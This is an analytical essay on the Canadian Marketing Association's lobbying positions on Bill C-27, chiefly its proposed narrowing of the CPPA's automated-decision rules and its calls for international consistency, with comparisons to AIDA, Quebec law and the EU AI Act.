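# The Canadian Marketing Association's position on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in Bill C-27

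## Bill C-27, its AI law and what the marketing association filed

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that combined a new privacy law with the country's first proposed law on artificial intelligence. It was introduced by the government in June 2022 but never passed. The AI portion, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have put duties on private firms that build or run AI systems, mostly for systems it called "high-impact". The Canadian Marketing Association (CMA), the trade body for marketers in Canada, lobbied on the bill, and Sara Clodman spoke for it before Parliament. The CMA wanted the bill to pass, but nearly everything it put in writing concerned privacy, so its views on AIDA are much less documented.

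The bill had three parts. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Part 2 would have created a tribunal where firms could challenge decisions of the Privacy Commissioner, the federal officer who oversees privacy law. Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

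Like AIDA in Part 3, the CPPA covered some uses of AI. It had rules for "automated decision systems", its term for technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. A company using machine learning to decide which customer gets which offer might have been subject to both laws, to the CPPA because it was handling personal information and to AIDA if the system counted as high-impact.

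### How AIDA would have worked

According to the lawyer Barry Sookman's (2023) analysis of the bill as tabled, AIDA was meant to set common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI, in line with international standards. It would require certain people to reduce the risks of harm and biased output from high-impact systems, and forbid making a system available if its use causes serious harm.

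The law applied to anyone carrying on a "regulated activity" in the course of international or interprovincial trade. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, that meant designing, developing or making available an AI system, managing its operations, or processing data about human activities for any of those purposes. Specific duties fell on five categories of persons, and one firm could belong to several. A retailer that licensed a recommendation engine and ran it in-house might have owed duties as the operator even though another company had built it. According to Mondaq's *Primer on AI Regulation in Canada*, the law excluded federal departments and Crown corporations, along with products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two intelligence agencies.

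As first drafted, AIDA defined an AI system as technology that processes data about human activities with some autonomy, using a neural network, machine learning, a genetic algorithm or another technique, to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. This definition is broad enough to cover software that scores sales leads or suggests products. The high-impact category was supposed to narrow the law's scope, but the bill left the criteria for that category to regulations that the government would write after the law passed.

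The Canadian Marketing Association's *Regulating AI* (2022), a guide for members that came out in September of that year, went through what a firm would have to do:

- assess whether its system was high-impact, and document the answer
- put measures in place to identify and reduce the risk of bias or harm
- publish information about the system and about those measures, for instance on a website
- follow new rules on how to anonymize data and use it afterwards
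- keep records and monitor the system
- notify the regulator if the use of a high-impact system caused material harm or was likely to

A new AI and Data Commissioner would monitor compliance and could call for audits. According to the association's summary, companies could be fined up to 5% of global revenue or $25 million, and individuals could face fines of up to $100,000 or jail. A company would not be convicted if it could show due diligence in trying to prevent the offence.

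The guide also comes closest to an early CMA verdict on AIDA. It warned members that "high-impact" and "material harm" still needed definitions. It also approvingly described the law as "intentionally a principles-based framework", one that states general duties and leaves the detail to guidance, codes or regulations, and argued that this would let the law outlast changes in technology. These remarks are slightly at odds, because marketers cannot tell whether the law covers them until that detail is settled. *Planned Obsolescence*, a report from CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic that wanted a stronger Act, also asked for more precise language and clearer definitions.

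### The minister's amendments of October and November 2023

The government announced changes to the bill fifteen months after introducing it. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, was the first witness when the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee) opened its study on 26 September 2023. He told members that the government would propose amendments to both the CPPA and AIDA. He outlined them in a letter to the committee on 3 October. In November he sent a second letter with the full text of the AIDA amendments and a guide to them from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

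The biggest change put a list of high-impact uses into the law itself, as a schedule. A system would count as high-impact if its intended use fell within one of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination
2. decisions on whether to provide services to a person, on the type or cost of those services, and on who gets priority
3. the processing of biometric information to identify people (except to authenticate someone who has consented) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
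4. the moderation of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, and the ranking of that content
5. health care and emergency services, except for AI that the law already regulates as a medical device
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in enforcing the law

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation. It would first have to weigh how severe and widespread the possible harms were, who would suffer them, and whether another law already dealt with the systems adequately. Within a class, the duties were meant to increase with the risk, so a low-risk use would require little work.

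None of the seven classes names marketing, but several come close. Class 2 covers the cost of services offered to an individual, which could include some personalized pricing, and class 4 covers the ranking systems that much online promotion depends on. The department's comment on class 1 gave "who to advertise jobs to" as an example of a decision that bias can affect. On a plain reading, routine campaign analytics would have fallen outside the classes. The list was probably good news for most marketers, since the original bill had given them no way of knowing whether their systems would be covered.

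Four other sets of changes accompanied it. The first concerned international alignment. The definition of an AI system would drop its references to particular techniques and follow the OECD's new wording, which is based on whether a system makes inferences. Obligations would begin only once a system was on the market or in use, so a firm would not have to prove compliance during research and development. If somebody substantially modified a system, whoever controlled the changes would be responsible for keeping it within the law. The remaining amendments would separate the duties of developers from those of firms that deploy or manage AI, add obligations for general-purpose systems such as those that generate text and images, and strengthen the Commissioner, partly by allowing more information to be shared with other regulators.

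### What the CMA put on the record

The CMA took an interest in AIDA from the start. Its 2022 guide announced a working group to shape the profession's input to government and invited members in the AI field to join. A year later Clodman attended the minister's appearance and described it in the Canadian Marketing Association's *Bill C-27* (2023), a post dated 28 September. The post lists the promised AIDA amendments accurately without giving an opinion on them. Clodman said the association had gone to express support for the bill, and what the post treats as urgent is "long-overdue privacy law reform".

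In October 2023, the Canadian Marketing Association's *Spotlight on advocacy* stated that the CMA had taken part that year, by invitation, in government consultations in six policy areas, including AIDA. It also reported more than 40 meetings with members of Parliament, senators, political staff and other decision-makers over 18 months. It describes the association's privacy work at some length but does not indicate what the CMA said about AIDA.

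The Canadian Marketing Association submitted its formal brief the same month. The cover of *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023) identifies it as a submission on the CPPA. The association urged the committee to adopt that law with targeted amendments on minors' data, consent, automated decision systems, de-identified and anonymized data, and a transition period of up to three years. It asked for the definition of automated decision systems to cover only those that replace human judgement. In the executive summary, the association also urged parliamentarians to advance Bill C-27, which then still included AIDA, but this general call is weak evidence of its position on AIDA itself.

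Clodman, then the CMA's vice-president of public affairs and thought leadership, appeared before the committee on 31 October 2023 with David Elder, head of the privacy and data protection group at the law firm Stikeman Elliott. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), the official transcript, Clodman said the association had 450 members, ranging from small firms to major brands, along with non-profit groups, public bodies, colleges and universities. In her opening statement, she called for speedy adoption of the CPPA and went into most detail on minors' data. Near the end, she listed three issues that she said were critically important but outside the CPPA's scope: competition problems around data monopolies, the protection of children from online harms, and "the use of AI, which falls under AIDA".

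The CMA gave no other evidence on AIDA. Clodman asked for no changes to it, and no member asked either witness about it. Members asked Clodman about children's data, small firms, consent and codes of practice. Elder came closest to the subject when a member asked whether people understand what they agree to when they click "Accept". Elder said they often do in simple transactions, but the average user might not when the use of algorithms is more complicated.

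This silence is weak evidence of what the CMA thought of AIDA. The committee was taking the privacy part first, and the Canadian Bankers Association said at the same sitting that it would comment on AIDA once the hearings got there. The minister had also not yet released the text of the AIDA amendments. Still, Clodman separated privacy from AI more sharply than the bill did. In its section on automated decisions, the CMA's own brief defended uses of AI, including one member's machine-learning tool for testing and adjusting advertising copy in real time, to argue for narrowing the CPPA.

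The association's later filings dealt only with privacy. The Canadian Marketing Association's *A More Effective Approach to Protecting Young People's Data* (2024) is a letter of 29 February 2024 to the committee's chair, signed by Clodman as chief public affairs and governance officer. The government had tabled a separate Online Harms Act that week, and the association argued that hate, bullying and sexual victimization should be dealt with in that act. It repeated its request that the CPPA's rules on minors bind only organizations that direct their business at minors or that know, or should know, that they hold minors' data. Otherwise, Clodman wrote, a shop selling coffee mugs would have to collect birth dates just to prove that it had complied. The Canadian Marketing Association's *A More Effective “Made in Canada” Approach to Privacy Law*, dated 18 March 2024, summarizes the association's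 proposed amendments and again deals only with the CPPA.

No separate CMA brief on AIDA has been found. The Canadian Marketing Association's *Advocacy Initiatives*, its catalogue of submissions, lists the CPPA brief but none on the AI law. The association's position therefore has to be inferred from the 2022 guide, Clodman's post and testimony, and what the CMA asked for in related debates, chiefly those on the CPPA's rules on automated decisions and an earlier consultation by the Privacy Commissioner on regulating AI through PIPEDA. These sources show how the association thought about AI rules in general, but they do not list any amendments it wanted to AIDA.

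### The end of the bill and what followed

By April 2024 the committee had finished hearing witnesses and had received numerous briefs, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2024) reported. The committee never sent the bill back to the House. The prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025 ended the session. All three parts of Bill C-27 died as a result, and PIPEDA stayed in force.

AIDA's return seemed possible for a time. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a response to the federal government's later consultation on a national AI strategy, still referred to the law as "to be possibly reintroduced". The CMA responded to the same consultation with its *CMA Submission to the Honourable Minister Solomon on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2025). According to its own summary of the submission, the CMA wanted investment in workforce training, frameworks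 for data sovereignty and incentives for innovation, and it pointed to the industry's voluntary standards on human oversight, transparency, bias and accountability.

In 2026, Bill C-36 is the prospective successor to the privacy part of Bill C-27. In a submission on the Privacy Act, a separate statute that governs how federal institutions handle personal information, the Canadian Marketing Association (CMA) asked the government to match that Act's definitions of personal data, de-identification and anonymization to those in Bill C-36, so that organizations would not have to work under two conflicting federal frameworks. In its submission for the 2027 budget, the CMA was still calling for an update to PIPEDA.

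The association's 2026 requests on AI are mostly for public money and support: a national training program, advisory services for businesses adopting the technology, and a tax credit to keep Canadian AI firms in Canada. The only AI rule it endorses in that year's list is a narrow duty to disclose automated and AI-driven telemarketing calls. Firms would be free to choose how they disclose them. The list mentions the government's AI for All strategy but no general AI statute to replace AIDA.

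## The CMA's case for narrower definitions and duties

The CMA's most detailed request about AI concerned the CPPA's rules on automated decision systems. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Runa Angus, a senior director in the federal industry department, said organizations must tell people that they use such systems, and a person can ask how a system used their information to reach a particular decision. Organizations would meet the first duty by publishing a "general account". Both duties applied only where a prediction, recommendation or decision could have a "significant impact" on the person.

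The Canadian Marketing Association supported both duties in its October 2023 brief, but asked the committee to change a few words.

| Provision | Bill C-27 | The CMA's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an automated decision system | Technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement | Technology that "replaces" human judgement |
| General account of the systems in use | Where they "could" have a significant impact | No change |
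| Explanation on request | Where the decision "could" have a significant impact | Where the decision "is likely to" have one |

The new definition would have had a larger effect than the change from "could" to "is likely to", because both duties depend on the definition, while the wording change affected only explanations. Tools that only assist staff would no longer have been covered by these rules, however serious the decision. The CMA kept the bill's list of techniques, which ranges from simple rules-based systems to neural networks.

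### The reasons for the amendment

The CMA defended its new definition by comparing software that guides staff to the written policies and job aids that companies already give staff so that they decide similar cases the same way. It argued that the software is no different in kind, since a person still makes the decision. As far as the association knew, nobody had ever considered requiring companies to disclose their written guidance, and it saw no need to start merely because the guidance now came from "a coded solution".

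This argument is persuasive for a refund policy turned into software, but less so for a score from a machine-learning model. An employee can read a policy, understand its purpose and notice when it doesn't fit the customer. A score may be only a number, with nothing to check it against. If the CMA were worried only about job aids, it could have asked to remove rules-based systems from the list of techniques, which would have exempted job aids but still covered opaque tools. According to the catalogue of submissions in the Canadian Marketing Association's *Government Submissions*, the CMA has called for a clear distinction between rules-based and AI-driven systems elsewhere, in its response to the Competition Bureau on algorithmic pricing.

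The CMA also argued that if companies had to disclose large amounts of innocuous information, consumers would struggle to tell what mattered. This is a fair worry about the general account, which everybody sees and which could easily grow too long to read. It is a weaker objection to explanations, because each goes only to a person who has asked for it. The brief's own survey evidence is mixed on this point. 61% of Canadians said that stronger requirements for plain and clear information would make them more comfortable sharing data, which supports disclosure as long as it is short.

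Finally, the CMA argued that the cost of broad duties would burden companies and discourage them from developing automated or partly automated systems, and that Canada would lose ground as a leader in automation. Lorraine Krugel of the Canadian Bankers Association made a more concrete version of this complaint to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. According to the transcript, she said that even an automated Excel spreadsheet could count, so a bank would have to look at almost everything it does. The "significant impact" limit only partly addresses her concern, because a company has to examine a system before it can say that the limit excludes it. The CMA did not estimate these costs or name a tool that a member would abandon. The cost figures in its brief come from studies of the European Union's privacy regulation as a whole.

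The association wanted to switch to "is likely to" so that companies would assess real risk and not "theoretical impacts". Suppose an electricity company's software sorts incoming calls, and one caller in a thousand is about to lose heating. A bad place in the queue could seriously hurt that caller, but it is unlikely to seriously hurt any given caller. The bill's wording arguably entitles a caller to an explanation that the CMA's wording would not require.

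The association made a similar argument about consent. The CPPA would have let companies use personal information without consent for a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person. The CMA called this "an impossibly strict standard", since a company would have to consider even the remotest harm, and asked to limit the test to effects that were "reasonably foreseeable". This was a smaller change than the one it wanted for automated decisions. A harm with a one-in-ten chance is reasonably foreseeable, but few people would call it likely. In its brief, the CMA did not say why the duty to explain automated decisions needed the higher threshold.

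Neither version of the clause says what makes an impact significant. The CMA was content to leave such details to the Privacy Commissioner's guidance or to industry codes and certifications, which could also settle what belongs in a general account and what explanation is reasonable. In 2020, when the Commissioner's office consulted on regulating AI through PIPEDA, the CMA likewise argued that the law should stay general and that industry standards should inform any later guidance or regulation on AI. On its *Artificial Intelligence Advocacy* page, the association still calls for flexible, principles-based AI rules. So it wanted the CPPA to define the scope of a duty precisely but describe in general terms how a company would carry it out.

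### The Privacy Commissioner's opposite proposal

Six months before the CMA filed its brief, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had asked the same committee to widen the duty to explain. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) recommended that organizations explain, on request, every prediction, recommendation, decision and instance of profiling by an automated decision system, whether or not its impact was significant. Bill C-11, C-27's 2020 predecessor, had not limited explanations to cases with a significant impact. The Commissioner's office warned that this limit would likely exclude online advertising, personalized news feeds and digital environments.

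It also wanted the law to mention profiling explicitly, as privacy laws in the EU, California and Quebec do. Otherwise, it said, the transparency rules might not cover opaque activities such as data brokering, the sale of datasets about people who typically don't know the datasets exist.

The CMA called the proposal on explanations "completely impractical for both organizations and consumers". It argued that most automated decisions are routine "micro-decisions" with no significant effect on anybody, and that many depend on one or two data points. It said companies could face large volumes of requests, some sent by automated tools, with no matching gain in privacy. The point about volume is good, because software can generate requests far faster than a small firm can answer them. The CMA also wrote that there was no basis for "restricting" such activity without a clear likelihood of significant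 impact, but a duty to explain an advertisement does not stop anyone from showing it.

The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. The Commissioner's office accepted the "significant impact" limit for the general account, saying it would likely strike a reasonable balance between transparency and compliance effort. Both sides also seem to have agreed that the limit on explanations would leave out most online advertising, though the Commissioner's office considered this a defect in the bill and the CMA thought the law should work that way.

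Some advertising might still have qualified. In a critique of the CPPA's rules on automated decisions, Sookman (2022) quoted guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on a similar phrase in European law, "similarly significant effect". Under that guidance, a decision can qualify if it affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and one that matters little to most people may be significant for a child or another vulnerable person. A Canadian regulator that followed this approach could have treated an ad for a high-interest loan differently from an ad for shoes.

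### The marketing examples under each wording

The CMA illustrated its case with everyday tools: AI that routes calls in a call centre, a website that withholds content it has no right to show in the user's country, chatbots that give personalized advice, and surveys that adapt to earlier answers. It also cited a media agency's tool that adjusts advertising copy, designs and offers in real time. The table shows whether, under each of the two versions of the CPPA, a company using each tool would have to explain a result to a customer who asked.

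| Tool | Bill C-27 | The CMA's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Call routing | Rarely, as when a delay could cut off an essential service | Almost never |
| Blocking content by country | No | No |
| Chatbot | If its advice could have a significant impact, for instance on a mortgage | If its advice is likely to have one |
| Adaptive survey | No | No |
| Real-time advertising tool | Not for wording or design; possibly for an offer of credit or insurance | Only if the offer is likely to have a significant impact |

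Most of these tools were safe under the bill as it stood. They are good examples against the Commissioner's proposal, which would have required a company to explain any of these results that concerned a particular person. They provide much less support for the CMA's own amendment, and none of them shows why the word "assists" had to be removed. Nobody approves each routed call or survey question, so these tools replace human judgement and would have remained automated decision systems under the CMA's definition. The brief's one clear example of a tool that informs staff is a speech-to-text system that a charity uses to learn how people feel about its service and to adjust its fundraising. That system may not make decisions about individuals.

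AIDA would have sorted the same tools differently. The CMA did not compare its examples with the seven high-impact classes, so any comparison is an interpretation of the amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent to the committee a month after the brief. The class on ranking online content looks the most threatening to marketers, but the department's explanation is about systems that large platforms use and their influence on what people see. A media agency's tool selects which version of a client's ad to run, and the platform's system then determines where that ad appears among other content. On this reading, only the platform's system would be high-impact. The distinction would be harder to draw for a tool built into the platform that both selects the version and determines who sees it.

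The class on services, which also covers their price and who gets priority, may have mattered more. Taken literally, it includes the CMA's two most innocuous examples: a call centre's routing software, if it determines who gets help first, and a streaming site that turns away viewers in the wrong country. The advertising tool could also fall into this class when it adjusts the price of a phone plan, though probably not when it discounts a pair of shoes, because the class refers to services and not goods. A chatbot that gave health advice would come under the health-care class. The adaptive survey seems to fit none of the seven classes, and neither does the charity's transcription system unless it analyses the voice itself to judge a caller's state of mind.

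AIDA's classes could be this broad because its duties would have increased with the risk. The CPPA's duty to provide an explanation would not have varied in this way, so the CMA had good reason to contest the threshold that triggered it. But the association's amendment would not have helped its members under AIDA. The department described the services class as covering AI systems that "feed into" decisions about services, so a tool would still have been covered if an employee made the final decision.

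### A credit score that a clerk nearly always follows

The word "assists" matters most for a kind of tool that the CMA did not discuss. Suppose a lender's software scores each applicant and a clerk makes the decision, following the score in 98 cases out of 100. Being denied a loan is plainly a significant impact, so the choice between "could" and "is likely to" makes no difference here.

Under the bill, an applicant whom the lender turns down can ask for an explanation because the software assists the clerk. Under the CMA's wording, whether the applicant has that right depends on what "replaces" means. One could argue that a score has replaced a clerk's judgement if the clerk almost never departs from it. But the CMA wrote in its executive summary that the definition should focus "solely on decisions that are fully automated", and a decision that a clerk signs is not fully automated. On that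 narrower reading, the applicant has no right to an explanation, and the lender doesn't have to mention the software in its general account. A company could then escape both duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

A witness on Bill C-27, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, pointed out that people who are refused a credit card are not told that the decision may have been automated, and wanted companies to have to tell them. Without that information, applicants may not know what to ask. AIDA's duties on bias and publication would have addressed only part of this problem, because the right to an explanation of one's own refusal was in the CPPA.

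An amendment could have addressed the CMA's concern about job aids without opening this gap, for example by excluding tools whose advice staff regularly question and overrule. Companies would have had to track how often staff did so, but that would have been a smaller burden than explaining every decision.

The government has still not adopted the CMA's definition. Bill C-36, the new privacy bill, had its first reading on 15 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada, and the law firm Blakes reports that it still covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. The government did move closer to the CMA's position on the threshold for explaining a decision. A company would have to explain a decision that could have a "legal or similarly significant effect", which Gowling WLG describes as a higher bar than "significant impact", although the word "could" remains. Torys (2026)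 calls the new test slightly narrower and notes that individuals would gain a right to make written representations to have an employee review the result. DLA Piper (2026) points out that C-36 contains no equivalent of AIDA. The wording of this privacy rule therefore matters more to the loan applicant than it did in 2023, when a second law might have covered the same software.

### A staged start over three years

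In its brief's summary, the CMA also asked for the CPPA to come into force in stages over three years. Under the slightly different proposal in the detailed section, companies would have to meet obligations resembling PIPEDA's immediately and would get either 24 or 36 months for everything new. Clodman told the committee that the association wanted a phased period similar to Quebec's. The two duties on automated decisions were new, so they would have been among the later ones to take effect.

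The CMA asked for time to comply with the CPPA because small firms might lack the staff to prepare quickly, and large ones would need to reprogram many complex systems and train the people who use them. Before a company can meet a duty to explain its automated tools to customers, for example, it has to find those tools and work out what each one does with personal information. The bankers asked for at least two years on similar grounds. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted 36 months for both the CPPA and AIDA, whereas the CMA's request covered only the CPPA.

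A three-year wait is in tension with the brief's claim that privacy reform "cannot wait". The CMA argued that companies could not start preparing until they knew the final rules, so Parliament should pass the law soon and enforce the new parts later. The brief did not specify whether the 24 or 36 months would run from royal assent, the final step in making a bill law, or from the day a particular provision came into force, which might be much later. Even if the period ran from royal assent, and the bill had become law in December 2024, Canadians would have waited until December 2026 or December 2027 for the right to an explanation.

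## The CMA's case for consistency with other jurisdictions

The Canadian Marketing Association (CMA) made its clearest request for internationally consistent AI rules in October 2025, nine months after AIDA died. In its submission on the next national AI strategy, it asked for a single federal standard "aligned with global norms" and with existing privacy and competition frameworks. It opposed separate provincial AI regimes, arguing that they would slow innovation and raise costs, particularly for small firms, without protecting consumers any better. The CMA did not say which global norms it meant, and it mentioned neither the EU's AI Act nor the OECD's work on AI.

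The CMA offered the government one benchmark, its own code of ethics. Under the code, firms should disclose their use of AI in significant decisions that affect consumers, "such as personalized content or product recommendations". Treating these decisions as significant is hard to reconcile with the CMA's claim in 2023 that most automated decisions are insignificant. Disclosure is a lighter duty than explaining each result, but if the government had adopted the code's idea of significance, its rules would have covered a lot of ordinary online marketing.

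No comparable CMA statement about AIDA itself has been found. The CMA's *What the new privacy bill means for marketers* (2022), a post from the week the government introduced Bill C-27, promised "a separate brief on the AI components". The post made this promise after offering overviews of the privacy rules, so the CMA may have meant an explainer for members rather than a filing to Parliament. The CMA's September 2022 guide to AIDA does not discuss foreign AI rules. The CMA argues for consistency most fully in the October 2023 brief on the CPPA.

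### Trade, the EU and the provinces

In that brief, the Canadian Marketing Association began with trade, which it put at about two-thirds of Canada's GDP. Modern trade involves moving personal data across borders, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending such data abroad. Transfers are easiest to countries whose privacy laws the EU has found "adequate", meaning that they protect people about as well as EU law does. Canada had this status, and the CMA argued that the country needed an updated privacy law to keep it and the UK equivalent. Without the EU status, a Canadian company that handles a French retailer's customer list would need another legal basis for receiving it, such as special contract terms.

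This is a reasonable argument for modernizing PIPEDA, but the CMA did not say how likely the EU was to withdraw its adequacy finding or which gaps in PIPEDA put that finding at risk. Nor did it discuss whether the amendments it proposed, most of which would have loosened the CPPA, might weaken Canada's case. The argument also has little bearing on AIDA. Adequacy depends on how a country protects personal data, so Canada could have kept it without an AI law.

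The CMA's second concern was a patchwork of provincial laws. It warned that if Parliament delayed, provinces would write or reform their own privacy laws to fill the gaps, which would confuse consumers and place "crippling demands" on small firms. The CMA had held this view for years. According to its catalogue of submissions, it had urged Ontario to keep relying on federal privacy law and British Columbia to wait for Ottawa before amending its own law. A federal law could have discouraged new provincial ones, but it would not have repealed Quebec's, so national firms would still have had at least two sets of rules to follow.

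Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights and the CMA both disliked differences between federal and provincial law, but they disagreed about which law should change. Balsillie wanted to raise the weaker standard. According to the House of Commons transcript of the 31 October 2023 hearing, he said every part of Bill C-27 should equal or exceed Quebec's law, arguing that businesses would otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest.

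### The precedents the CMA chose

The brief cites other jurisdictions in support of several specific requests.

| Issue | Precedent | What the CMA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' data | US, Californian and EU rules | Duties only for firms that target minors, or that know or should know they hold minors' data |
| Use of data without consent | The EU's "legitimate interests" ground | To keep and widen the CPPA's similar exception |
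| Automated decisions | Quebec's privacy law | To cover only fully automated decisions |
| Transition | Quebec's three-year phase-in | Up to three years to comply |

Each of these precedents supports a lighter duty or more time, but the CMA did not ask for lighter rules on every point. It described the CPPA's fines as the strongest in the G7 without asking Parliament to lower them to other countries' levels. It also supported recognizing privacy as a fundamental right in the bill's preamble.

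Quebec is the most relevant precedent for AI. The CMA said Quebec places special requirements only on decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", and it presented its own definition, which drops the word "assists", as consistent with that approach. With matching definitions, a company with customers in Montreal and Toronto could keep one inventory of its automated systems and train its staff once.

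The comparison covers only the definition, though. The CMA also wanted to limit explanations to decisions likely to have a significant impact, and it did not say whether Quebec has any such limit. If Quebec has none, a company would have to explain every fully automated decision to a customer in Montreal but only the significant ones to a customer in Toronto, so using the same definition in both places would save it little. In its earlier submission on Bill 64, the bill that became Quebec's law, the CMA had also objected to provisions inspired by the GDPR, including additional transparency requirements.

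The brief's other Canadian comparison is weaker. The CMA said the CPPA's definition was broader than the Treasury Board's definition for federal departments, which covers only "administrative decisions". But that limit concerns the kind of decision, not whether a person takes part in it. The Treasury Board's directive on automated decision-making also covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, the same wording the CMA wanted to change in the CPPA.

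### The warning against the GDPR

The CMA wanted to stay aligned with the EU but warned Parliament not to copy the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In its brief, the association blamed the GDPR's "overly prescriptive and complex provisions" for consent fatigue, high costs for regulators and small firms, and obstacles to cross-border business. At the hearing, it said the GDPR required "pages of box-ticking" and that even privacy lawyers had trouble understanding it. The CMA preferred a made-in-Canada law that borrowed other countries' successes and avoided their mistakes.

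These positions are compatible. Adequacy requires a comparable level of protection rather than the same clauses, so Canada could in principle satisfy the EU with a simpler law. A small firm might prefer one general duty to several pages of detailed requirements, even if both protected its customers equally well.

The CMA gave no test for telling other jurisdictions' successes from their missteps. It considered the legitimate-interests ground worth borrowing, though the ground comes from the same regulation as the rules it criticized. Nor has the CMA always welcomed global standards. It later asked the Standards Council of Canada to oppose a proposed international standard for digital marketing, arguing that the standard could undermine Canada's established benchmarks and create unnecessary complexity. Selective alignment is a coherent policy, but consistency alone cannot justify a particular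 choice, so the CMA still had to show that each foreign rule it wanted to borrow was a good one.

The brief relies on what it calls "an additional 20 critical studies" from the previous year as evidence that the GDPR was a bad model. Its main figures come from a University of Oxford study. According to the CMA, the study showed that enforcement of the GDPR in 2018 cut the profits of European businesses subject to the law by an average of 8.1%, with cuts of 8.5% for small and medium-sized firms and 12.5% for small IT firms. The CMA concluded that the burden fell mainly on smaller firms. The figure for small and medium-sized firms is weak support for this, since it is only 0.4 percentage points above the average, and the stronger IT figure covers only one sector.

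The CMA also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study, which it says found that the GDPR hurt small app developers and contributed to fewer apps reaching the market. It says another paper found that personal data processing had become more concentrated, especially among web technology vendors. These findings matter to marketers, who buy tools from such firms and may end up with fewer suppliers. The CMA's other evidence is more mixed. Its figure for Europe's share of the platform economy, 3% three years after the GDPR took effect, comes from a *Forbes* article and does not show what the share would have been without the law. The claim that 72% of consumers find cookie requests annoying comes from a privacy consultancy's blog.

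Even if the figures are right, they do not show whether firms lost money because the rules were too detailed, which is the CMA's complaint, or because the rules stopped profitable uses of data, which may have been their purpose. If the limits on data use caused the losses, a simpler law that protected people equally well could cost firms about as much. Lost profits also do not measure what consumers gained.

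The studies are even weaker evidence about AIDA, because the GDPR applies to almost every organization that handles personal data, including a shop with a mailing list, whereas most of AIDA's duties would have applied only to high-impact systems. The one lesson that applies to AIDA is that compliance has fixed costs, such as legal advice and record-keeping, which take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. That would have been a good reason to scale AIDA's duties to the size of the business, but it does not help decide which foreign AI law Canada should have followed.

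### What the Chamber and the bankers asked of AIDA

Other business groups applied the argument for consistency directly to AIDA. At the October hearing, Ulrike Bahr-Gedalia of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce said that "interoperability is paramount". Interoperability means that a firm complying with one country's rules can comply with another's at little extra cost. Her colleague Catherine Fortin LeFaivre warned that Canada should not "regulate in a vacuum" and wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from the privacy law so that it could consult longer.

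In a letter of 1 March 2024, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the minister's amendments would make AIDA's high-impact category "materially broader" than the EU AI Act's high-risk one, so far more low-risk uses of AI would face requirements in Canada than in the EU. It wanted AIDA itself to specify that future regulations must align with international frameworks. It also objected to criminal penalties, which it said no other country had proposed, and to applying the duties to systems already in operation.

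The claim about breadth is right for the two classes closest to marketing. AIDA's class for services covered decisions about services of any kind, while the EU Act's high-risk list covers services only in certain fields, such as public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. A call centre's routing software or a tool that prices phone plans could therefore have been high-impact in Canada without being high-risk in the EU. The EU list also has no general entry for moderating or ranking online content.

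The claim is less accurate for the two laws as a whole. The EU list includes education and critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, but AIDA had no separate class for either. The EU Act also binds public authorities, while AIDA excluded federal departments.

The EU Act has another feature the Chamber wanted for AIDA, an exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Marketers would have gained less from this than other firms, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

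Some of the Chamber's proposed remedies were careless. It asked for a definition of an AI system closer to the OECD's, but the wording it suggested is identical to the government's amendment. It also asked the government to limit the services class to government services. Because AIDA already excluded federal departments, the class would then have covered little beyond companies that supply AI to other governments. It would have excluded private lenders, landlords and insurers, although the Chamber's own list of consequential uses includes credit, housing and insurance.

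Lawyers also disagreed about how well AIDA matched foreign law. Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government to propose further amendments to federal privacy reform* (2023) said the planned amendments would bring it closer to the EU's proposed AI Act, partly through stricter requirements at various stages of a system's life. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* said AIDA never achieved the harmony its supporters promised, and that similar terms do not make laws compatible. Both can be true, since the amendments copied some of the EU's structure but drew wider categories. Mondaq's main example, that AIDA automatically deemed general-purpose AI "high-risk", is overstated, because the amendments gave general-purpose systems separate duties.

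The Canadian Bankers Association's *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024) made a more modest request. It called for coordination with international partners, especially in the G7, to ensure "a degree of interoperability and harmony" between AI laws and related rules on privacy and cybersecurity. The association treated alignment with the OECD's definition as optional and was more concerned that the definition not be too broad.

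The bankers were also worried about inconsistency within Bill C-27, because AIDA and the CPPA had different transparency requirements and thresholds of harm. The association suggested replacing AIDA's public description of each high-impact system with a "general account" like the one in the CPPA. This would have saved work for marketers covered by both laws, but the public would have learned less about individual systems, including the measures taken to reduce their risks.

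Matching foreign AI rules is also harder when those rules keep changing. Fortin LeFaivre cited the White House's executive order on AI, issued the day before she testified, as something Canada should take into account. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months to the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. A Canadian law that copied either text would have needed amending to stay aligned. The Chamber's idea of putting alignment into regulations handles this better, because cabinet can change regulations without a new Act. But firms would then have less certainty about their duties, and the Chamber also wanted certainty.

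### Matching the Privacy Act to Bill C-36

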